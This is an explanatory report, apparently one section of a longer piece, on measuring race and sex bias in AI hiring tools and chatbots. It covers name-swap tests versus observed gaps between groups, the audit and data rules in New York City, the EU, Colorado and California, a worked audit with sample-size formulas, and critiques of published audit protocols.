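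A compromise is to count only some of the ways in which sex or race could affect the outcome. An analyst draws a diagram of these paths, decides which are fair, and measures the effect along the rest. Phenomenal World (2019) describes this approach, known as path-specific effects. In the Berkeley case, an analyst might treat the choice of department as fair and count only a department's reaction to the applicant's sex. The calculation cannot justify treating department choice as fair, though. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from mathematics could reasonably count that path as well.

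### Can race or sex be changed on its own?

Both views depend on the assumption that it makes sense to separate a person's race from everything else about them. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes around New York made up as a white man.

Because American schools are segregated and unequal, an employer may take the same high school diploma to mean less on a resume with a Black name than on one with a white name. A researcher could instead give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but that might prompt other assumptions. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no credential is neutral in a racially stratified society. Sex raises the same problem. A man and a woman who bring identical resumes to an interview and wear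 identical skirts differ in more than sex, because the skirt means something different on each.

The argument also has a moral side. An employer who disliked freckles would be irrational, and an experiment that added freckles to photographs could prove the dislike. Race is different because of its history and its place in society, which no experiment of this kind measures. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the point to the Berkeley figures. People associate mathematics with men, and that association is part of what sex means in our society. Asking how women would fare if they chose departments as men do therefore means asking about a different society, and the answer may have little bearing on fairness in this one.

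Kohler-Hausmann calls correspondence experiments important and valuable, and argues that they reveal discrimination because most people already agree that applicants with the credentials shown deserve the same response whatever their race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) add that Black names prompt beliefs about criminal records as well as class. Deciding whether to count those beliefs as part of the effect of race requires a theory of fair treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often present the decision as a technical one.

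Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that a name swap changes a signal of race and doesn't need to change race itself. Buyers pay more for an authentic painting than for a near-perfect forgery, purely because of how society values art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a seller could measure how much authenticity adds to the price by listing a genuine painting as a forgery. Similarly, race can be socially constructed and still have effects that an experimenter can test by changing its signals.

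Weinberger accepts that this works only when the experimenter can isolate the signal. After the 2016 presidential debates, academics staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton, partly for smiling so much. But people read the same smile differently in a man and a woman, so this doesn't show that Clinton's gender made no difference. A fairer test would have to change the smile too, and perhaps everything else about the performance.

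By this standard, name swaps work better for resumes than for real conversations. An auditor can replace Lakisha with Emily on a resume, but no short list of edits would turn a Black user's conversation into the one the same person would have had if they were White.

Mossé and colleagues defend causal tests differently, by treating race as a high-level description of many lower-level features. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. The redness caused the peck, even though nobody can change the redness without changing the exact shade. Similarly, race can cause an outcome even though changing it means changing some of the features that make it up. The researcher has to state which features those are, and others can dispute the list. For example, when Gaebler and colleagues replaced the applicants' colleges, they treated a historically Black college as a sign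 of race, but another auditor might have kept it as part of the applicant's education.

Despite these arguments, the name effect still measures how the output changes when the name changes. But the arguments weaken the inference that this change is "the effect of race", and they are a reason for auditors to state which differences between applicants should be allowed to affect the output.

### Which content effects are acceptable?

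Many cases are easier to settle than the general dispute. Suppose a school needs a physics teacher, and more applicants in one group have a physics degree. A model that favors the degree creates a content effect, but the school has a good reason to want a teacher with that degree. Similarly, if a chatbot user mentions a heart condition and later asks about chest pain, the earlier mention should change the advice.

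Information that is relevant to a hiring decision is not always fair to use. Work experience predicts job performance, but the experiments by Bohren and colleagues show how earlier discrimination can limit who gets that experience. A recommendation letter may contain useful information along with the writer's assumptions about women. An employer might keep the experience requirement and drop the letters, or offer training to people who lack experience. Knowing that a model reads work histories and letters accurately isn't enough to decide which policy is fair.

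The link between pets and medical advice is much harder to defend. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models were more likely to tell users to see a doctor after conversations about animals or pets. One of the medical questions is about having trouble staying asleep for several days, and the answer shouldn't depend on whether the user previously asked about a dog. In PRISM, women, non-binary people and people in Europe and the Americas discuss pets more than others do, so an irrelevant topic can lead to different advice for different groups. The advice would be inconsistent even if every group discussed pets equally often. A name-swap test would miss the problem because the user's name doesn't cause it.

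Auditors can judge some differences against a right answer. Kearney and colleagues based their benefits questions on eligibility information from the US government. One is whether anything might disqualify a family member of someone who died on active military duty from burial benefits. The answer doesn't depend on what else the user has discussed, yet models were more likely to say that users deserved benefits after conversations about job searches and less likely after conversations about luxuries. When two histories produce opposite answers to the same question, an auditor can tell that at least one is wrong without a theory of race. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared answers across groups but did not count the errors, so it is unknown which groups received more wrong advice.

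Salary questions have no official answer, but an auditor can still ask for consistency, because each question describes the job and the applicant's experience.

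## Which kind of evidence do laws on bias audits ask for, and who holds the data?

Laws also differ on what counts as evidence of bias. New York City requires results from real applicants and accepts test data only as a substitute. EU law nearly reverses this for race, since a company may use data on people's actual race only if synthetic or other data would not be enough.

| Rule | Real outcomes, a controlled test, or either? | Position in early December 2026 |
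|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Real outcomes, with test data as a fallback | In force |
| EU AI Act | Either, but data on race only as a last resort | Companies can already use such data; duties for hiring tools start in December 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Apparently neither | Starts January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| California, employment regulations | Either; testing is optional but can count in a lawsuit | In force |
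| US federal law, Title VII | No required audit; disparate-impact claims start from real outcomes | Statute unchanged, but the Justice Department disputes this kind of liability |

### New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and has enforced the law since July 2023.

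The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, the city's term for the adverse impact ratio, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also does not require an employer to take any particular action over a low one, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

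The figures must normally come from historical data, which are records of the tool's use on real candidates. Several employers can pool their records, but an employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, and the summary must explain why the auditor used it and how it was produced. For example, the rules bar an employer with three years of sufficient records from relying on test data but allow an agency with only six months of records to do so.

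The department lets the auditor decide what "statistically significant" means. It also refers employers that don't collect applicants' race and sex to the same exception, so an employer may be able to use test data just because it didn't ask applicants for this information. But auditors are not allowed to infer the missing race or sex. This rules out all the methods based on names and addresses, including BIRDiE, the one that came closest to the true gap among North Carolina voters.

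The rules define test data as any data that aren't historical, and the department has set no standards for them. A name-swap test could therefore qualify, but its impact ratio would measure something different from one calculated from real outcomes. In case 1 of the first section, swapping names on group a's applications gives a ratio of 46/48, or 0.96, while real outcomes give 46/55, or 0.84. A reader who saw only the words "impact ratio" could not tell which of these the auditor had calculated.

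For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, 50, but with standard deviations of 10 and 8. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 65, it interviews 6.7% of the first group and 3.0% of the second, a ratio of about 0.45.

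### What employers have published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. Some auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which should give every group a similar result whatever the real tool does.

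The historical data had gaps as well. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose an employer selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and another x applicants have no recorded group. The group's true selection rate must then lie between

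s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower figure applies if all the unrecorded applicants belong to the group and the employer rejected them, and the higher figure applies if it selected them all.

The sample audit in the city's rules shows how wide this range can be. The employer selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and about 52% of White applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.84. Another 250 applicants have no recorded sex or race. If race is missing for all 250, the Black selection rate could be from 27% to 66%. With the White rate held fixed, the ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27.

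The applicants with missing data probably don't all belong to one group. If the 250 have the same racial mix as the other applicants, about 38 of them are Black, and the range narrows to between 0.77 and 0.94, which still includes values on both sides of 0.8. In the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second.

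As published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Some are probably due to chance, because these comparisons involve more and smaller groups than comparisons by sex alone. In a second sample audit in the city's rules, one group has only four Pacific Islander men, so a single person changes its rate by 25 percentage points. Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men are 2.4% of the sample.

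Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others may not be breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets these conditions. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), an earlier search for audits, is named after this problem, because a missing audit might mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law doesn't cover its tool.

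The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its bias audit law in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

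The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner and more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits, but it wouldn't fix the problems with medians and test data, because the rules allow them.

### The European Union

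The EU AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also represent the people the system is meant for. The article does not prescribe a statistic or a type of test, so a developer could use name swaps, data from real groups or both.

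A separate provision, Article 4a, limits the use of sensitive data for this purpose. Sensitive data includes race, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, which ordinary data-protection law still covers. A developer can therefore compare real men and women more easily than real people from different ethnic groups.

The EU AI Act's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction* lets a developer use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective. Name swaps on invented applications don't require data on anyone's actual race, so they are among the options a developer has to consider first. But they cannot measure an observed gap, such as whether a tool gives real applicants from an ethnic minority lower scores. A developer who needs to measure that gap has a good argument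 that synthetic data would not be effective, and would have to record that reason.

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), created Article 4a in July 2026. The article extends a permission that only developers of high-risk systems had before. It also covers companies that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI. This includes employers, who are more likely than developers to have records of real applicants. The extension does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

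Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, connects the earlier version of this permission to a conflict between non-discrimination law and data-protection law. Finding discrimination can require data that privacy law restricts. The National Law Review reported that, while the Omnibus was under discussion, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended that companies use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. The final text keeps that condition.

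The permission already applies, but the duty to examine data for bias does not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

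### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes it as a law about transparency, documentation and consumer rights that applies when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. A company can tell an applicant that it used such a tool without measuring a name effect or an observed gap.

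The Colorado law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

California's Civil Rights Council regulations on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. They don't require an audit, but if someone sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results. Name-swap tests and data from self-identified people could both count. Employers must also keep records of automated decisions for four years, which preserves data that an auditor would need to compare real outcomes later.

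### Which evidence supports which claim?

Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, doesn't require bias audits, but either measurement can become evidence in a lawsuit. A name effect best supports a claim of disparate treatment, but a test on invented applicants doesn't show what happened to the person who is suing. Rerunning that person's application under a different name, on the version of the tool that rejected it, would give better evidence. A court would still have to decide whose motive counts when a model's output depends on a name.

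Title VII also protects White and male applicants, who can use name effects to support their claims. In the callback tests described earlier, several recent models favored Black names and most favored women.

The observed gap in a disparate impact claim should ideally come from one employer's applicants, at the cut-off that employer used. A New York audit that pools several companies' records may therefore be poor evidence against any one of them. Showing that the tool has no name effect does not defeat the claim, since the diploma requirement in *Griggs* had no name effect either and was still unlawful. A name effect can help the applicant, though, because an employer would struggle to justify it as job-related.

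In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a maker of hiring software after employers using its tools rejected more than 100 of his applications. He alleged that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact to proceed. The court was deciding only whether Mobley had alleged enough for the case to continue, not whether the software was biased. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the case is also a test of whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims under state law.

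If courts accepted the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, claims based only on an observed gap would be weaker, and plaintiffs would have more reason to look for a name effect. New York's audit requirement would remain because the city's rules, though they cite the federal guidelines, contain their own definition of the impact ratio.

### Getting data on real groups

Employers often ask applicants to state their race and sex voluntarily, and may keep the answers for years. The language model's developer and outside researchers usually don't see them. In New York, a software vendor can collect several employers' records for an auditor, but the public gets only the totals. Anyone with access to a model can run a name-swap test without personal data, which is probably one reason the method is common.

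Public records laws are one way to get the data, as in the Texas teacher-hiring study. But those records lacked self-reported race and gender, so the researchers had to classify applicants who had not chosen to join a study.

A chatbot company could survey its users and link the answers to their conversations. The company would then hold a person's stated race alongside everything they had asked about health, money or family, and a leak would expose both. Many people would not answer the survey. Researchers can recruit paid participants instead, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM, but they may not write as they would in private.

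People could also download their own chat histories and donate them, along with a statement of the groups they belong to. This would capture ordinary use, but a donor's chats may include a friend's medical problem or a colleague's email, and those people haven't agreed to share this information. Researchers can delete such details, but the deletions may also remove the content that made the chatbot answer differently.

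A trusted third party can collect applicants' race without revealing it to the employer or the auditor. The employer gives each applicant a code number and sends the third party a list of codes and results. The applicants send the third party their codes and their race. The third party matches the two lists and releases only each group's selection rate.

Even a selection rate can reveal private information. If a group has four members and its rate is 0%, anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group can tell that the employer rejected them. To prevent this, the third party can add a random number to the count of selected applicants before it calculates the rate. In a common version of this method, called differential privacy, the random number has a standard deviation of √2/ε people, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, that is about 1.4 people. The error is 0.4 percentage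 points for a group of 390 and 35 points for a group of four, so for the smallest groups, a random number large enough to protect privacy makes the estimate useless.

EU law makes such arrangements harder. Companies that rely on Article 4a may not transfer sensitive data to other parties or give them access to it. Read literally, this rule excludes outside auditors, so the company might have to run the comparison itself and share only the results. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, so a later auditor may be unable to check the original result. People can still give their data directly to an independent body, because explicit consent is a separate legal basis.

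A company can estimate race from names and addresses instead of asking most people, but an auditor still needs some self-identified data to check the estimates. The people who lose privacy include those who declined to state their race and have it estimated anyway. The company also needs addresses, which a chatbot may have no other reason to collect. Keeping only group totals is less intrusive than storing a guess on each person's record, but the company still has to process everyone's name and address to calculate the totals.

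## How can an audit combine the two kinds of measurement?

An employer that has applicants' stated race on file can measure the observed gap and the name effect on the same applications. Suppose a retail chain shortlists applicants for store manager jobs using a language model that reads each resume and answers yes or no. Over two years, 10,000 people who described themselves as Black and 10,000 who described themselves as White have applied.

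### A worked audit

The auditor first writes down a claim that the results could contradict. Here the chain claims that its shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differ by no more than 2 percentage points, and that changing a typical White name on a resume to a typical Black one changes the rate by no more than 1 point. The limit for the name change is tighter because a name has no bearing on how well someone would run a store.

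The claim needs tolerances because almost any difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough test. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, had so many resume summaries that even length differences of less than one token were significant.

The auditor also has to specify which model version, instructions and settings the claim covers. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring test on two models with reasoning switched on, and the small advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009. The intervals overlap, so the drop could be due to chance, but an auditor should still test the setting the employer uses.

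The auditor then runs four versions of every resume through the model. The name has to change everywhere it appears, including in the email address and filename, while the rest of the resume stays the same.

| Version of the resume | Black applicants shortlisted | White applicants shortlisted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 47% | 51% | −4 points |
| Typical Black name | 46% | 49.5% | −3.5 points |
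| Typical White name | 48% | 51% | −3 points |
| No name | 48% | 51% | −3 points |

For the resumes as submitted, the observed gap is −4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to −2.6. The whole interval lies beyond the 2-point tolerance, so the claim about shortlisting rates fails. The adverse impact ratio is 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

On Black applicants' resumes, a typical Black name lowers the rate from 48% to 46%, a name effect of −2 points. If the auditor used 50 names for each group, the interval for this effect might run from −2.6 to −1.4, so the claim about names fails too.

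Black applicants' rate is 47% under the names they submitted and 48% under typical White names. The difference is only 1 point because many of them have names such as Joshua or Ashley. The other 3 points of the gap between Black and White applicants are a content effect, since the rates are still 48% and 51% when everyone has a typical White name. The equation in the first section is for the case where everyone has a name typical of their group, so it would give a gap of 5 points here, 2 from names and 3 from content.

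Removing the names recovers the 1 point but leaves the other 3. It also doesn't make the resumes anonymous. In Chen and Xiao's study, the remaining clues to ethnic background were in a section on interests and community work. An employer could delete such a section, but that might hurt the applicant. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between the same resume with and without the section, the models chose the version with it about 59% to 65% of the time.

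The auditor now has to find out what in the resumes produces the 3 points. Suppose the model marks people down for time out of work, which is more common among the chain's Black applicants. The auditor can test for this in much the same way as for names, by editing the breaks out of the same resumes and running the model on them again. If the difference between the groups falls to 1 point, the chain has to decide whether breaks predict how well someone manages a store. If breaks don't predict this, the chain can tell the model to ignore them. The auditor should then repeat the audit on later applicants, because a fix that works on one set of resumes may not work on another.

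### Reading the four patterns

As with the equivalence tests described earlier, an auditor should call a gap absent only if its whole interval lies within the tolerance, and present only if the whole interval lies beyond it. In the example, the 3-point gap that remains without names has an interval from −4.4 to −1.6, which includes gaps both smaller and larger than the 2-point tolerance. The auditor would need more applicants to decide whether hiding names is enough.

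When both results are clear, there are four possible patterns.

| Observed gap | Name effect | What the auditor can conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The model reacts to names, which may explain some, all or none of the gap | Hide the names and measure the gap again |
| Present | Absent | Something other than the tested names causes the gap | Edit other features one at a time, and check whether each one is relevant to the job |
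| Absent | Present | The model reacts to names, but content offsets the effect or few applicants have such names | Estimate the gap without names before hiding them |
| Absent | Absent | The claim holds for this model, job, cut-off and set of names | Compare error rates, and repeat the audit when the model or instructions change |

If an audit finds both an effect of names and a disparity from other sources, hiding the names can either narrow or widen the overall gap. In the worked audit, both put Black applicants at a disadvantage, so hiding the names narrows the gap. If the model had favored Black names, hiding them would have widened it.

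When outcomes differ between groups of self-identified applicants but swapping names has no effect, auditors can't tell whether the tool is fair until they know which features of the applications produce the gap and whether the employer has good reason to use them. Without that information, it is a mistake for a vendor to present the name-swap result as proof of fairness or for a critic to present the gap as proof of bias.

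If there is a name effect but no gap, the employer is treating some applicants differently because of their names, which is still wrong. But hiding the names can create a gap, as in case 2 of the first section, where a bonus for group a's names offset a loss on content. The employer should look into the content effect before removing the bonus.

Even with no gap and no name effect, the model may make more mistakes about one group. Suppose the Black applicants are better qualified on average. A model that shortlists half of each group then probably rejects qualified Black applicants more often than qualified White ones. To find out, the auditor needs a measure of qualification that doesn't come from the model, such as interviews with a random sample of applicants that includes people the model rejected.

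### How many applications, and how many names?

To compare two separate groups of equal size, an auditor needs about this many people in each:

n ≈ 16·p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the selection rate and δ is the gap to detect. With n people in each group, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of δ. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up from 15.7. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the extra 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. For a 2-point gap near a 50% selection rate, n is 16 × 0.25/0.02², or 10,000 people in each group.

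A name swap needs far fewer applications because the auditor compares each one with itself:

number of pairs ≈ 7.84·d/δ²

Here d is the share of pairs in which the decision changes with the name, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If d is 5%, detecting a 2-point effect takes 7.84 × 0.05/0.02², or 980 pairs. The auditor can estimate d beforehand from a pilot with a few hundred pairs. Since d may be higher than 5%, the table also gives the numbers for 15%.

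| Difference to detect | People needed in each group | Pairs needed if 5% of decisions change | Pairs needed if 15% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,500 | 245 | 735 |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 980 | 2,940 |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 3,920 | 11,760 |

These numbers of pairs are enough only if the test also uses enough names. Names from the same group can have different effects, so five Black names may do better or worse than Black names in general. If σ is the standard deviation of these effects, n the number of pairs and m the number of names for each group, the standard error of the name effect is roughly

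√(d/n + 2σ²/m)

Adding texts reduces only d/n. Suppose σ is 1 point and the auditor uses five names for each group. Even with millions of texts, the standard error can't fall below √(2/5), or 0.63 points, so the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.63, or about 1.8 points. With 50 names for each group, the smallest detectable effect falls to about 0.6 points.

A name-swap test can generate many more texts without adding names. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) tested ColBERTv2, a model that scores how well documents match a search. The test combined 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 templates into 55,440 swaps, all drawn from the same 60 names. Kong warned that these were not 55,440 independent samples, and calculated margins of error by resampling whole name pairs, professions or templates.

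Names don't always vary this much. Vohra and Ravikiran used only five for each combination of race and gender, and leaving out any one of them barely changed the results. But an auditor can't know this beforehand, and adding names takes almost no extra work. With 980 resumes, using 50 names per group about 20 times each is better than using five names 196 times each. Drawing the names at random from published lists, as Gao and colleagues did, also keeps the auditor from choosing names that favor a particular result.

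### Checks on the audit itself

An auditor who tries enough cut-offs, name lists and statistical tests can often find a combination that gives the desired answer. Committing to a written plan before seeing any results prevents this. The plan should state the main comparison, the tolerances, and how the auditor will handle refusals and unusable answers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) requires auditors to set the pass mark in advance and calls changing it afterwards "threshold-shopping".

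The auditor also has to check that the model associates each name with the intended group, by asking it in a separate session which group the name suggests. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check this, and they acknowledge that weak associations could have reduced the differences they found. Even when the association is strong, the chatbot studies showed that indicating the group through dialect or an explicit statement can give a different result.

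Swapping names within the same group shows how many of the changed decisions are noise. Suppose that in the worked audit, replacing Emily with Sarah changes 4% of decisions and replacing Emily with Lakisha changes 5%. Most of the changes are then probably unrelated to race, even though the average effect of 2 points is related to it. Running the same resume twice is a weaker check, because it measures only the model's randomness, not its reaction to different letters. When Kong replaced words with invented strings, ColBERTv2's scores changed by an average of about 14%, slightly more than the 11% for swaps between real names. Changing a number changed the scores by only 1.5%.

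Testing several question formats matters because the format alone can create a gap. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two resumes, candidates from minority backgrounds appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below four-fifths. The models were mostly choosing whichever resume came first. When they were allowed to call a tie, seven of the nine models did so for at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent gap disappeared. An employer that uses a model both to rate and to rank applicants should have both uses tested.

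Formats also differ in precision. In the hiring test by Vohra and Ravikiran, the original sample could reliably detect differences between Black and White names as small as 0.05 standard deviations for ratings, but only 0.22 or larger for rankings. If an auditor had reported only "no significant difference" for both, readers could not have told that the ranking result was much weaker evidence of no difference.

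An auditor can test the whole analysis by planting a disparity of known size. In a copy of the results, the auditor changes "yes" to "no" for 200 of the 10,000 resumes with typical Black names and repeats the calculation. The estimated name effect should move by 2 percentage points. If it doesn't, the auditor may have mixed up the group labels or dropped some data. Planting gaps of several sizes, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their triage rankings, also shows which gaps are too small for the test to detect.

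Finally, the auditor has to correct for the number of comparisons. With 36 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is an 84% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg method for this, as did Yashwant and colleagues. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/36, the next with 0.05 × 2/36, and so on. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as a finding, along with all the smaller ones. This limits the expected share of findings that are false to 5%.

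### What published protocols measure

No protocol in the table includes everything described above, and only the Texas study has both kinds of measurement.

| Protocol | Compares real groups | Swaps identities | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's audit rules | Yes, by stated race and sex | Not required | Independent auditor |
| Texas teacher-hiring study | Yes, by race and gender coded from videos | Yes | Whether models perceive the cue; reworded instructions |
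| Vohra and Ravikiran | No | Yes | Fixed plan, same-group names, planted gaps, three formats |
| Yashwant and colleagues | No | Yes | Thresholds set in advance, correction for many comparisons |

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, published their audit protocol for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and rank applications, in August 2026. A language model first writes resumes that give no sign of identity, some qualified for the job and some not. It then rewrites each one to suggest a particular sex, age, place of residence, language background or disability. A second kind of model ranks the resumes by how closely they match the job description, and nine measures each produce a verdict of pass, investigate or fail. In an example with five jobs, 100 base resumes and ten versions of each, 86 of the 90 verdicts were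 "pass" and the other four were "investigate".

Including unqualified candidates is a good idea because a test with only qualified ones would miss a system that promotes unqualified people from a favored group.

The ranking step has a serious weakness, however, because the protocol ranks each resume only against others in the same version. If a system lowers every score in one version by the same amount, the order doesn't change and the same people stay in the top ten. Eight of the nine measures depend on these rankings, so only the average change in score could reveal the penalty. Real applicants all compete in one list, where the same penalty could push everyone in the penalized group off the shortlist. An auditor could fix this by changing one resume at a time and ranking it among the unchanged ones.

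The overall risk score can also hide a failure. It counts each "fail" as 3 and each "investigate" as 1, then divides the total by three times the number of verdicts. If one version failed all nine measures and everything else passed, the score would be 27/270, or 0.10. The protocol would label this low risk because it is below 0.15.

Every other version in the example also differs from the neutral one in at least two characteristics. The only version whose rankings changed enough to need investigation described an older woman with a disability, so the result can't show which characteristic mattered. Yashwant and colleagues accept that invented resumes are only a proxy for real applicants, and recommend monitoring real use as well.

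AI developers test their models before release and describe the tests in a document called a system card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists a first-person fairness evaluation under bias. The evaluation shares its name with the company's 2024 study that swapped user names in ChatGPT requests. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on evaluations that include "bias and integrity". An employer can use such tests to spot possible problems with a model, but they don't include the employer's applicants, instructions or cut-off, so they can't replace either measurement in the worked audit.

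### When only one measurement is affordable

One objection to a full audit is that only large companies can run it, because few employers have 20,000 applicants who have stated their race. Yashwant and colleagues add that writing test resumes by hand is too expensive to repeat every time a company updates its software.

An employer can avoid writing many of the test applications by using its own past applications. A name swap on 980 of them takes only 1,960 model runs. The shortage of applicants is harder to solve. Near a 50% selection rate, the smallest gap in selection rates that a comparison of two groups can reliably detect is about 200/√n percentage points, with n people in each group. An employer with 150 Black and 150 White applicants could detect a gap of about 16 points. If it swapped names on all 300 applications and 5% of decisions changed, it could detect a name effect of about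 3.6 points, provided it used enough names.

An employer with several thousand applicants in each group should therefore measure the observed gap first. It already has the decisions, so it doesn't need to run the model again, and the comparison covers content effects as well as names. Recent tests have mostly found small name effects, so an employer that runs only a name swap could easily be reassured and miss a larger content effect.

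A small employer should start with the name-swap test, because it has too few outcomes of its own to detect any but a very large gap. If the names affect the decisions, it can then hide them. It still won't know whether the content of the applications produces a gap, but its software vendor may be able to find out by pooling outcomes from many customers.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that developers study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose whom they serve, while the companies that deploy a system run rigorous evaluations, since they are closer to its users. That is reasonable for a large employer, but a small one can't produce enough data to measure the observed gap, however much it is willing to pay, so the vendor is better placed to measure it. Each employer should still run a few hundred name swaps with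 its own instructions and cut-off, because the vendor's pooled result may not apply to it.
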